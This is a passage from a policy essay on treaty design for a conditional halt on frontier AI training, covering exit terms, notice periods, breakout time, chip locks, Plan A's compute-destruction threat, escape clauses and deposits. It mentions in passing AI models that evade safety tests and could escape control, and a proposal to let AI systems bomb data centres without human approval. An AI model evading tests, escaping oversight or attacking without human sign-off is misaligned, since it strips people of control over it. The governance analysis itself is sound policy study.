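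Finke also grades seven ways of relaxing or ending an agreement on four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether AI has really become safer, even when companies try to game it. *Verifiability* is how easily members can tell that the condition has been met. *Sovereignty* is how much freedom it leaves members, and *precedent* is its record in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
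|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

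The grades are his judgement, and he gives no scoring method. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Withdrawal for extraordinary events scores low on accuracy because a state may leave for reasons unrelated to whether AI is safe. He keeps it largely because a state outside the agreement might develop frontier AI. He also argues more generally that states will probably want a plausible way out, and that they are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty.

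That argument is in tension with Finke's reliance on reputation. A government that gives proper notice breaks no promise, so the easier it is to leave lawfully, the less concern for its reputation will keep it in. Finke would probably reply that making exit hard wouldn't keep the government in either, and would also lead it to run a secret programme.

He acknowledges that his fixed term also has a drawback. If developers expect the agreement to lapse, they can spend its last year preparing, and anyone who wants it to end knows when to lobby.

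### What the other proposals leave out

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional halt but don't include exit terms or state how long the treaty would last. They compare other groups' proposals on thresholds, safety tests, security audits, inspections and incentives, but not on exit. These omissions may only reflect how early the discussion is, since researchers have mostly been trying to establish what a treaty should restrict and whether inspectors could check compliance.

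Trager and others propose an international body that would certify states that meet its AI safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Leaving would be costly even without an exit clause, because a state that dropped out would lose its certificate and, with it, part of its market. That would be a serious loss for a small exporter, but the United States and China each have a home market large enough to support an AI industry.

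| | MIRI's draft | Finke | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When training limits bind | At once | At once | When a model fails its tests |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, extendable by two | Not stated |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events, or no right to leave if no outsider could catch up | Not stated |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months | Not stated |
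| Duties before leaving | Give up or disable AI chips and chipmaking machines | None stated | Not stated |
| Main reason to stay | Sanctions, sabotage and force | Reputation | Trade and shared benefits |

### Four months or twelve

A notice period is meant to give other states time to react. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the departing state needs to do something dangerous. Gan estimates this for secret programmes but doesn't model a state that announces its exit, so the comparison with notice periods below is not his.

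| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to reach the leader's frozen level | Time for the leader to gain a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 7.0 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 3.9 months |

The last column uses Gan's variant in which the leader's programme also speeds up as compute grows, and a lead is decisive once it equals the progress made in the first twelve months at full speed.

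Suppose first that the follower honours its notice. It announces its exit a year into the pause and waits twelve months before it starts training. Because the stock of chips has kept growing, it then needs only 5.7 months to catch up, so it draws level 17.7 months after the announcement. If it had started training on the day of the announcement, it would have drawn level after 8.6 months. Twelve months' notice therefore delays it by about nine months, while four months' notice delays it by only about three, so the longer notice gives a much better warning.

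The result reverses if the departing state begins training in secret on the day it gives notice. A follower that did this a year into the pause would catch up more than three months before a twelve-month notice ran out, and one that did it two years in would catch up more than six months before. The other state would still be bound by the halt unless inspectors could prove a breach. With four months' notice, the other state would be free 4.6 months before the follower caught up in the first case and 1.7 months before in the second. Even four months is slightly too long against a leader that cheats two years into the pause, and barely short enough against a follower with as much compute as the leader, which in Gan's calculation needs only 4.4 months from the first day to catch up.

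A long notice period therefore warns other states only if inspectors stay until it ends. If they leave early, it protects a state that is cheating. Gan similarly argues that an inspection system sure to find a secret programme within a year is good enough at the start of a pause, but by month 12 it could find the programme after the follower had caught up. Drafters could shorten the notice period as the halt went on, or let the other parties resume training as soon as the departing state obstructed an inspection.

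A state that has given notice of withdrawal can prepare to leave without cheating, by buying hardware that the treaty doesn't forbid. In Gan's model, the stock of compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a twelve-month notice period and grows by about 60% in four months. MIRI's chip-removal rule would prevent this buildup.

Before a halt begins, a notice period serves a different purpose, which is to keep a state from leaving once it expects the halt to bind it. In April, Orvia's engineers expect their model to fail its test in September. Under Finke's four-month notice period, Orvia could give notice that month and be free in August, before the test. Under MIRI's twelve-month period, it would be bound until the following April, about half a year into the halt. Four months is reasonable for a state that fears a state outside the treaty, but it is too short for one that can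 foresee its own duty to halt.

### What a conditional treaty would have to add

A conditional treaty needs rules for members that leave just before a halt, dispute the finding that triggers it, or leave in the halt's first weeks. The MIRI and Finke drafts don't need such rules because their limits apply from the start.

A conditional treaty could let members leave on short notice while it is dormant and specify in advance that stricter exit terms apply once the danger begins. Finke expects governments to care less about sovereignty and precedent when they are more afraid of AI. But they would be signing the treaty while the danger still looks distant, when they will probably resist strict terms.

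**Between warning and activation.** The treaty would need a warning level below the trigger. For Orvia and Tamrin, it might be five evasions in a hundred test runs, about half the score that triggers the halt. Once a score reached that level, any new withdrawal notice would take twelve months to take effect. Orvia's score of seven in March would then have prevented its quick exit in April. Laboratories would have to report their own test results within days, because their engineers see a bad score before any government does. Some states would leave before the warning instead, but that would be less harmful, since they would know less about what they were escaping and the others would have longer to respond.

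**Disputes over the trigger.** MIRI's draft sets a useful timetable for complaints in general. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that doesn't settle the matter, it goes to the Executive Council. With two rival states as members, the Council could easily deadlock over whether Orvia's model scored twelve or nine.

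The treaty would therefore need a default for when the two states disagree about whether the trigger was met. If the halt begins unless both agree that it was not met, Tamrin can impose a halt on Orvia by insisting on the higher score. If the halt begins only when both agree that it was met, Orvia can avoid one by insisting on the lower score. The first rule seems less dangerous, because Tamrin would have to stop training too. A joint team could repeat the test within a month, using instructions that both sides had agreed beforehand. Any notice period should pause during the dispute, or Orvia could prolong the dispute until the notice ran out. The pauses would also need a limit, perhaps sixty days in total, so that Tamrin couldn't keep Orvia in the treaty through repeated complaints.

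**A bar on leaving after activation.** The treaty could forbid members to give notice of withdrawal for a fixed time after the halt begins. A state could still leave during that time, but it would be openly breaching the treaty instead of withdrawing lawfully, and an open breach damages a state's reputation more than any other kind of exit. Governments would also have to live with the halt for a while before deciding to abandon it.

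The bar on withdrawal shouldn't last much longer than members have reasons to comply. In Gan's baseline, those reasons run out at about month 19. A twelve-month bar followed by four months' notice would hold a state until month 16, but twelve months' notice would hold it until month 24. For the last five months, the state would be legally bound to an agreement it no longer wanted, and it might well suspend or cheat instead. If the leader's programme also speeds up, the reasons run out at about month 12, when the bar alone would end. Gan's inputs are too uncertain to set a specific number of months, but negotiators should judge the bar and the notice period by their combined length.

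Finke's scenario suggests one exception to a bar on early withdrawal. If a country outside the treaty passed the compute threshold, members would have good reason to leave early, and a bar with no exception might drive them to break it. But a member that wanted to leave could help an outside country pass the threshold, for instance by letting its companies build data centres there. The exception would therefore have to exclude any outside country that got its chips or money from the state invoking it.

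## Physical limits that make leaving slow or useless

A bar on withdrawal holds Orvia only while Orvia respects it. If Orvia could gain nothing for two years by leaving, Tamrin would have two years to react and would need much less from the treaty's text. Arms control negotiators call this interval *breakout time*, the time a state needs after breaking out to reach the dangerous or decisive level. MIRI's draft tries to lengthen it by making a departing state hand over its chips when it has the least reason to cooperate. Governments could instead build in the delay while they still want the halt.

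### The one-year target in the Iran deal

Six powers negotiated a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015. American officials estimated beforehand that Iran needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They wanted at least a year, so that inspectors could notice and governments could agree on a response. Three limits did most of the work:

- Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% for 15 years, against about 90% in a weapon.
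- It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, weighed as the gas that centrifuges use, also for 15 years.
- It could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, for ten years.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, and one of the old centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year. Part of that work is already done in a stock of low-enriched uranium.

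| Case | Work left for one bomb | Work possible in a year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal: about 10,000 centrifuges running, several tonnes of stock | 1,500 | 9,000 | 2 months |
| Fewer centrifuges, same stock | 1,500 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| Smaller stock, same centrifuges | 4,400 | 9,000 | 6 months |
| Both limits | 4,400 | 4,600 | 12 months |

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and put some 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal. Neither cut would have been enough alone. The calculation covered only declared sites, so inspectors also watched Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge workshops for signs of a secret plant.

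The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for more than a year, then exceeded them step by step. It could take centrifuges out of storage, but it had to enrich a new stock from the beginning. In early 2021 American officials put breakout time at three to four months. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress it was about twelve days, because Iran now had uranium enriched to 60%, which needed very little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

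The limits did not keep the United States or Iran in the deal, but they gave other governments almost three years between the American exit and a return to roughly the old breakout time. The talks held in that time failed. Breakout time would have shrunk even if everyone had stayed. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that it would fall almost to zero after about thirteen years, as Iran gained the right to use faster centrifuges.

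### Setting the pause level by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 applies the same target to AI. It would cap AI capability far enough below the dangerous level that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from the cap to that level. "Dangerous" here means AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack.

The proposal calls for such a wide margin because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment. Each kilogram of enriched uranium takes about the same work as the last, but each better AI model helps its makers build the next one. The last fifth of the way to danger may therefore go faster than the fifth before it. Governments could still respond if a three-year estimate turned out to be one year, but probably not if a one-year estimate turned out to be four months.

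This version of the pause requires capping how many chips anyone may hold and deleting models above the permitted level. An authority overseeing the pause could lower that level later, for example if a more efficient training method leaked. Chips and models trade off, as centrifuges and enriched uranium did in Iran, so a pause that allows a stronger model might have the same breakout time as one that allows a weaker model and twice as many chips.

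A state that left would lose its head start because it would have to retrain the deleted models, but the delay may be short. The author thinks that AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself, so today's frontier models already fail the test, and leans towards deleting the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But models that anyone can download are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall those. Deleting the leaders' models would therefore delay a state by well under a year, and the rest of the margin would have to come from cutting the number of chips. Nobody could be sure that every copy was deleted either, since a model fits on a few disks.

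Barten's trigger stops training when AI comes too close to escaping control, which is when breakout time is shortest. When Orvia's model scores twelve, Orvia may be months from what both governments fear. Under the proposal, a trigger chosen to leave more breakout time would have to come much earlier, perhaps before the score of seven in March. Governments would then have to stop on weaker evidence and while less frightened.

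### Chips that cannot train

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, describe a "hardwired pause" from a report they wrote with other researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. Some of these chips would have a model's design and learned values built into their circuits. Training repeatedly adjusts those values, so it can't be done on a chip where they are fixed. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived.

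The states that host the chip supply chain would have control. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Only a few countries supply refined rare earths and high-purity quartz. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) summarise in *Is a pause enforceable?*, reports that three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, governments could therefore stop production altogether. Factories that make frontier chips are too large and complex to keep secret today.

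Once the old chips are gone, a state that leaves has nothing to train with. The professors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. They don't estimate how long a leaver would need to rebuild. The factories and old chip designs would still exist, so a state with its own factories might need only a year or so to make a useful number of training chips. A state without factories would have to persuade Taiwan or South Korea to make chips for it, which the United States could probably do more easily than China. China does make some AI chips itself, though in smaller numbers.

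The barrier is weakest on the day the halt begins, because every old chip still works and the replacements take years to build. The professors acknowledge that countries might not trust the pause without a thorough count of existing chips. They also suggest "scientific preserves", sites under international control where researchers could still train models openly, but the host state could seize such a site.

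Chips that run a single model would make leaving slow, but they would find few buyers until after activation. A dormant treaty permits new models, and buyers have little use for such a chip when a better model arrives every few months. The professors point out that a pause on new models would make these chips worth buying, but the pause would begin only at activation.

### Keys that two governments hold

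From 1958 to 1963 Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that neither country could launch alone, because a British and an American officer each held a key. Joint keys for AI would work similarly: the chips in a data centre would run only while they received current licences from both governments, so either government could stop them by withholding its licence. One design would gather most frontier chips into a few secure sites and give member states a collective off-switch.

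A leaver would still own its chips but would lose the use of them at once. Rebuilding would take as long as bypassing the lock or replacing the chips, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how long either would take. *How to Catch a GPU* and the other work on enforcement mostly concern finding chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates locking chips by withholding a licence as still needing research, and as politically speculative because governments guard their sovereignty.

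A milder lock would limit how fast chips can exchange data outside a small approved group, so that nobody could connect enough of them for frontier training. This lock does not exist yet either, and researchers are learning to train over slow connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model) across continents over ordinary internet links, though those models are far smaller than frontier models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds no analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training without hindering ordinary scientific computing.

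Anyone who stole Tamrin's key could threaten to shut down much of Orvia's economy, and anyone who disabled the lock could free Orvia from it without Tamrin noticing. Tamrin could also use its key in an unrelated dispute, much as China suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan. A key that applied only to training would reduce the risk to the economy, because hospitals and banks could keep using AI while the governments argued. But the chips would have to distinguish training from ordinary use, and their makers would need to show that a determined government couldn't disguise one as the other.

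### Plan A

The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence and wants to slow it until the world is ready. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The United States and China first locate existing chips, then move them to data centres that the other side inspects. They also jointly control new production. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips through their size, power use and sales records.

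Plan A allows compute to grow enormously while it holds back software progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be one month away by 2033, because it would have so many more chips. The same effect shrinks the response window in Gan's model. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates the size of the effect from the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes runaway progress about five times faster. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the plan broke down in 2033, runaway progress that would have taken a year would be 25 times faster and take two weeks. In 2040, it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

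Kokotajlo's remedy is to destroy whatever the two countries built after the deal, so that both return to roughly where they started. He calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, and recommends two ways of achieving it:

- New chips would need a regular code from the rival country and would stop working without it.
- The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could reach them.

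If the deal failed, each country could seize or wreck the other's data centres abroad. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their own chips before capture. He argues that missiles aimed at data centres outside Washington could start a world war, whereas losing a site in Mongolia would be expensive but kill few people. He recommends both a technical switch and building abroad, because some politicians will distrust a switch that an engineer might have rigged, and others will refuse to build abroad.

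A party that left would therefore lose all the compute it had gained from the deal but keep what it had before. How long it would take to rebuild would depend on what else survived. Forethought points out that by the 2030s a country with chip factories and billions of robots could replace its data centres quickly, so the rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too. Plan A puts the factories and robots in special zones that the rival can reach. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would wreck most of the physical economy.

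### What makes a good hostage

Data centres within a rival's reach are hostages, and hostages are an old way to make promises believable. A ruler who sent his son to live at a rival's court could credibly promise peace, because he would lose his son if he went to war. Schelling described the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of the same exchange, with whole populations as the hostages.

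In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson analyzed when hostages support a bargain between firms. A supplier may have to build a plant that is useful to only one customer, who could later walk away. If the customer puts up a hostage, something it would lose by leaving, the supplier can safely build. But if the supplier values the hostage too, it has a reason to invent a breach and keep it. The best hostage is therefore something its owner values highly and its holder has no use for. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

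Gan's model has no hostages, but its baseline can illustrate why this matters. Suppose Orvia's data centres abroad are worth 2 to it. Leaving gains Orvia 0.7, so a 35% chance of losing them would cancel the gain. Now suppose Tamrin seizes them without provocation and both countries return to racing, which is worth 1.0 to each. If Tamrin can use the captured chips as well as Orvia could, it gets 3.0, more than the 2.5 it gets from the halt, and only the fear of losing its own data centres in return would restrain it. If the chips are useless to anyone but Orvia, Tamrin gets 1.0 and has no reason to seize them.

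If staff destroy their own chips before capture, the captor gains nothing and the owner still loses them, which makes the chips a good hostage. A switch that stops the chips works even better, because it leaves nothing worth capturing. The weak point of third-country sites is the host government, which could tax the data centres, take them over or sell access to one side. Kokotajlo treats this leverage as an advantage, because it would make countries volunteer. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might accept data centres in return for a share of them and a right to see inside. Combining his two methods, by placing chips that need a foreign code in third countries, would make a host less tempted to seize the chips. The host could not run them, though it could still stop the owner from using them.

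### Whether anyone would press the button

In nuclear deterrence, the fear of losing its own cities stops a state from attacking first. Forethought observes that under Plan A, the fear of retaliation instead discourages a state from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres in response, the United States would destroy China's. China could avoid that by doing nothing or by joining the race.

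Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and wants them to be, so that nobody wipes out a rival's compute over a tariff. Governments would settle smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy and save destruction for something worse than losing their data centres. When his interviewer presses him, he describes how this could fail. A new American president who favours AI takes office, researchers have made real progress on safety, and some companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are doubtful but not terrified, and he says they may be "too chicken" to act. If so, the United States goes ahead while everyone else hopes for the best. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had several extra years to prepare.

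Suppose destroying data centres ends Orvia's programme and restores the halt, but each country loses data centres worth L. In Gan's baseline, Tamrin gets 2.5 − L by destroying and 1.0 by racing, so it should destroy if L is below 1.5. After a finding that puts the risk of a lone advance at 34% and of a race at 68%, Tamrin's best alternative is to wait, which is worth 0.46, so it would accept a loss of up to about 2.0. A frightening finding therefore makes the threat to destroy data centres more believable, although it made the threat to restart less believable.

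But if Orvia has already copied its new model to safety and can continue on its older chips, destruction doesn't restore the halt, and Tamrin gets a race minus L, which is always worse than a race. Forethought expects something like this. Runaway progress might take days, inspectors might need days to be sure, and a government that had planned its exit would have prepared to save its work and defend its sites. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval, which would take the automatic penalty behind snapback much further. It would also make a false alarm catastrophic, and acting on evidence as disputed as Orvia's score of twelve or nine would risk one.

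### The leader's advantage

Destroying the newer chips would hurt China more than the United States. By 2040, in Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country also keeps chips in storage that match its position before the deal, and the United States has 80% of that stock while China has 8%. Destroying everything newer would raise the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. If China responded to an American exit this way, it would make the United States relatively stronger, and Beijing would surely notice this before signing.

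If nobody destroyed anything, China would benefit instead, because Plan A makes research public and lets China nearly catch up in compute. China would then start a new race much closer to the United States than it is today. Forethought worries more about this outcome than about one that favours the United States. Neither government can easily accept a safeguard whose failure favours its rival, and each can point to such a case under Plan A.

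One alternative is to stop hardware growth and let software improve slowly. This keeps breakout time longer because a state that leaves must first build its data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable variant, but his main objection is that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, whereas a data centre can be destroyed. He also expects that safer AI designs may need more compute. Forethought replies that governments can freeze hardware first and allow more later, but would struggle to remove it once built. A conditional halt already stops frontier training, so a freeze on new data centres would fit it better than Plan A's hardware growth does.

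### Better algorithms

All of these limits work by controlling chips, so they weaken as training needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that governments could enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, because governments could probably find a hidden site of that size if its owner was not trying hard to conceal it. The threshold may be higher if the owner actively conceals the site. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would have cost roughly $300 million, a small sum for a government or a large company.

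Plan A's estimate is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would need more than ten years to reach runaway AI improvement with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss. But once someone could train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment, no agreement between states that distrust each other would work. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted governments to keep efficient algorithms secret and to place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another answered that both governments would then know the algorithms and could run them in secret, so the deal would survive only if each was too frightened to do so.

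Kokotajlo has a good reply to people whose main fear is hidden projects. If a small secret site could reach superintelligence in two years, the huge open data centres could do it in months, so the world would be in far worse danger without a deal. This supports having a deal but doesn't show that it would last, because anyone who left would still need only a few chips.

### Building the limits before activation

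*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out what governments would need to be able to stop frontier training. All large groups of AI chips would have to be in monitored data centres. The chips would need tamper-resistant monitoring, and authorities would have to track production so that new chips went only to those sites. Governments would also have to restrict research that helps people evade the limits, such as research on spreading training over many places.

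Little of this technology exists. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the project itself rates work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule, yet its scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, the hardware would cost several billion dollars at first and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

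Rapid growth in compute does a lot of harm once a halt begins, but before then it could make leaving less useful. If the stock of chips doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, chips made before signature would be a sixteenth of the total two years later. A treaty that required locks in new chips from the first day would cover almost all chips by then, and a state that left would fall back to the compute it had when it signed. If the halt were triggered after six months, half the chips would have no lock.

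That requirement would make Barten's treaty much harder to sign. Governments would have to give a rival some control over their newest chips while AI still looked safe, and chip buyers would pay for locks that might never be used. Waiting for a warning sign would cost less but would probably be too late. Orvia's engineers foresaw the September result six months ahead, but the monitoring equipment alone would take at least a year.

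## Temporary relief, deposits and trade benefits as alternatives to withdrawal

A halt could easily begin before anyone has fitted locks to the chips. Orvia's government would then face every pressure to leave, with little to slow it down. Some of those pressures might be temporary, such as an election two months away or the looming bankruptcy of an idle data centre's owner. Trade treaties deal with temporary pressure by letting a member break a rule for a while, in exchange for compensation, and then return to compliance.

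### What an exemption should cost

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked when states gain from an *escape clause*, which lets a member suspend a promise without violating the treaty or ending it. In their model, two governments trade year after year, and the domestic pressure on each to break the agreement changes unpredictably. Each year a government can comply, break the rule and pay a fixed price, or break the rule without paying, in which case the other government never cooperates again.

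The numbers in this example are invented. Compared with having no treaty, mutual compliance is worth 1 a year to each state. A government gains 0.5 by breaking the rule in a normal year and 5.5 in a crisis year, and each government has a crisis one year in ten. Each breach reduces the other state's payoff by 2. A government that uses the exemption pays the price to the other state, and both governments value next year's payoffs at 80% of this year's.

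| Price of one year's exemption | What the governments do | Value of the treaty to each state today |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both break the rule every year | 0 |
| 0.5 to 5.4 | Each breaks it only in a crisis, then returns | 6.75 |
| Above 5.4 | Both comply until the first crisis, then the treaty ends | 3.8 |

If the price of an exemption is too low, each state gains an average of 1 a year from its own breaches and loses 2 from the other's, which cancels the benefit of the treaty. At a moderate price, the treaty is worth 1.35 a year. Its future is then worth 5.4 today, the most a government would give up to keep it. If the price is above 5.4, a government in a crisis leaves to gain 5.5. There is a 19% chance each year that at least one government has a crisis, so the treaty lasts about five years on average. The result is the same if the treaty allows no exemptions.

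A government pays voluntarily to keep the treaty in force, so the treaty's institution only has to confirm the payment and tell the other members. Rosendorff and Milner also think exemptions make a treaty easier to sign, since governments bargain less hard over terms that can be relaxed later. They add that neither side knows in advance who will need the relief. This uncertainty helps less in a halt, where Orvia already knows it is nine months ahead.

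Rosendorff and Milner note that the ABM and INF treaties let a party withdraw but had no escape clause that would let it break the rules temporarily. They suggest that unexpected domestic pressure is weaker in arms control than in trade, because the public and interest groups are less involved and the military often helps to negotiate. An AI halt would be more like a trade treaty in this respect. Some of the world's largest companies would lose money from the first day of the halt and lobby against it, so by this reasoning a halt needs an escape clause more than the missile treaties did.

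### Trade safeguards

Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Safeguards*, a member may raise barriers against a product if a surge of imports causes or threatens serious injury to its own producers. It must first hold a public investigation. The barriers can last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the member must loosen them at regular intervals. Once they end, it must normally wait as long as they lasted, and at least two years, before protecting the same product again.

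A government that imposes a safeguard is supposed to compensate the exporting countries with equivalent trade concessions. If the two sides can't agree within 30 days, the exporters may withdraw equivalent concessions of their own. They have to wait three years if the safeguard follows the rules and responds to an absolute rise in imports.

The three-year wait was meant to make safeguards easier to use. Before 1995, exporters could demand compensation or retaliate immediately. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked the safeguard clause only about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which require no compensation, more than two thousand times after 1970, and pressed exporters to accept supposedly voluntary limits. The 1995 rules also banned those limits.

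Bown (2002) observed that governments had never found the cheaper exemption particularly appealing. According to *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a trade-law blog post, governments opened a record 34 new investigations in 2002 and between 4 and 16 a year from 2022 to 2025. The author counted 21 by June 2026 and thinks Chinese exports are part of the reason.

Legal risk probably kept the number of safeguards down. *United States Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, a commentary on the best-known case, describes the legal requirements as so incoherent that a government faces "near certainty of defeat" if another WTO member challenges it. In that case, President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs on steel in March 2002 and planned to keep them for three years. He lifted them in December 2003, after the WTO ruled against them, partly because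 the European Union had threatened to retaliate.

The record of anti-dumping duties is a warning to drafters that governments under pressure use whichever way out burdens them least. Orvia, for example, would call the September test faulty if doing so were free and temporary relief required a large payment.

### Emergency derogations

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government temporarily suspend some rights (a *derogation*) in "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The government may go only as far as the emergency strictly requires. It must tell the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, what measures it is taking and when they end. It can never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment.

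A government that derogates pays no compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights can review what it did. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009 the court accepted that there had been an emergency but found the detentions disproportionate. The court usually gives governments wide discretion in deciding whether an emergency exists.

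Most of the evidence on abuse comes from a similar clause in a United Nations treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In *Emergency and Escape*, Helfer, Hafner-Burton and Fariss (2011) study derogations between 1976 and 2007 and argue that governments use them to buy time and to signal to voters and courts that restrictions on rights are lawful and temporary. In *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, Comstock (2026) cites several studies that associate derogations with worsening human rights. But governments derogate in emergencies, when rights often get worse anyway.

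The pandemic was a better test, because nearly every government faced the same emergency. Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss conclude in *Pandemic Pass* that states that derogated were generally sincere and were not covering up abuse. They also warn that emergency restrictions can be hard to roll back. Only about 20 of the 173 states that could have derogated from the covenant did so in the period Comstock studied, although many more restricted movement and assembly.

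A government can derogate by sending little more than a letter, so under Rosendorff and Milner's model governments should do it very often. They rarely do, probably because they can often restrict rights without derogating and face no penalty. During a halt, a government might likewise prefer to breach quietly rather than announce that it needs relief.

The most useful part of Article 15 for a halt is its list of rights that no emergency can suspend. A treaty could include the ban on frontier training in such a list and let states derogate from other duties.

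### Why a training run can't be a temporary breach

Imports resume when a steel tariff ends, but an exempted training run leaves Orvia with a new model, and deleting that model would not undo what Orvia's engineers had learned.

In the invented example, if Orvia's new model causes Tamrin a loss of 2 every year from then on, rather than only once, the harm is worth 10 today, while Orvia's gain is still 5.5. If nothing else changes, an exemption for crises lowers the treaty's value to 0.55 a year. The most either government would pay to keep the treaty then falls from 5.4 to 2.2, which is about a fifth of the harm. Orvia would leave if it had to pay for all of the harm.

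Letting both states train at the same time would remove Tamrin's complaint but not the danger that the new models could escape control. It would also suspend the halt, so drafters should treat it as a decision to lift the halt rather than as relief.

Some kinds of relief would leave much less behind:

| Relief | Pressure it eases | What remains when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Wider commercial use of existing models | Lost revenue | Model outputs that someone could use in later training |
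| Extra computing for safety research at a shared site | Fear that the halt is wasting time | Knowledge that might also make AI more capable |
| Public payments to owners of idle data centres | Bankruptcies and lay-offs | Government debt |
| An emergency inspection of the other state within days | Suspicion of secret training | Some knowledge of its data centres |

Barten's treaty restricts training but not use, so selling more access to existing models would not be a concession. To offer this relief, the treaty would have to cap use when the halt began and loosen the cap later. It would also have to keep existing models out of AI research, because a better training method would be as permanent a gain as a new model. Extra computing for safety research carries a similar risk, which both states could reduce by agreeing on the projects and sharing all the results. The extra computing should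 come from existing chips, since new ones would shorten the response window.

Public payments are the easiest relief to reverse. Orvia could make them without Tamrin's permission, and a treaty could let richer members contribute. The payments would have to be very large if a halt threatened anything like the trillions of dollars Trump mentioned.

Drafters could copy the trade rules on timing by giving each kind of relief a fixed end date and a waiting period before a state could use it again. Emergency inspections should have no waiting period, since a frightened government would need an inspection quickly.

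### Deposits a state would lose by breaking out

A treaty could also ask states to deposit something valuable in advance and get it back only if they comply. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested this in laboratory experiments. Players first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose how much to contribute to a shared benefit, and those who kept their commitments got their deposits back.

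McEvoy explains in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* that a penalty must be large enough to deter and that states must believe someone will impose it. This is easier to believe with a deposit, because the holder only has to keep it, whereas governments have to enforce sanctions against a trading partner even when the sanctions are fixed in advance.

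A deposit is safest with a holder that gains nothing by keeping it, so a neutral central bank would be a better choice than the other state. The United States and Iran set a precedent in 1981, when they agreed to put $1 billion of Iranian money in an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims upheld by an international tribunal. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid many claims, but Iran stopped topping it up in the 1990s. In a halt, forfeited money should go to a recipient that neither state has much interest in funding, such as a fund for poor countries. Someone would still have to rule on disputed scores like twelve and nine before the holder could act.

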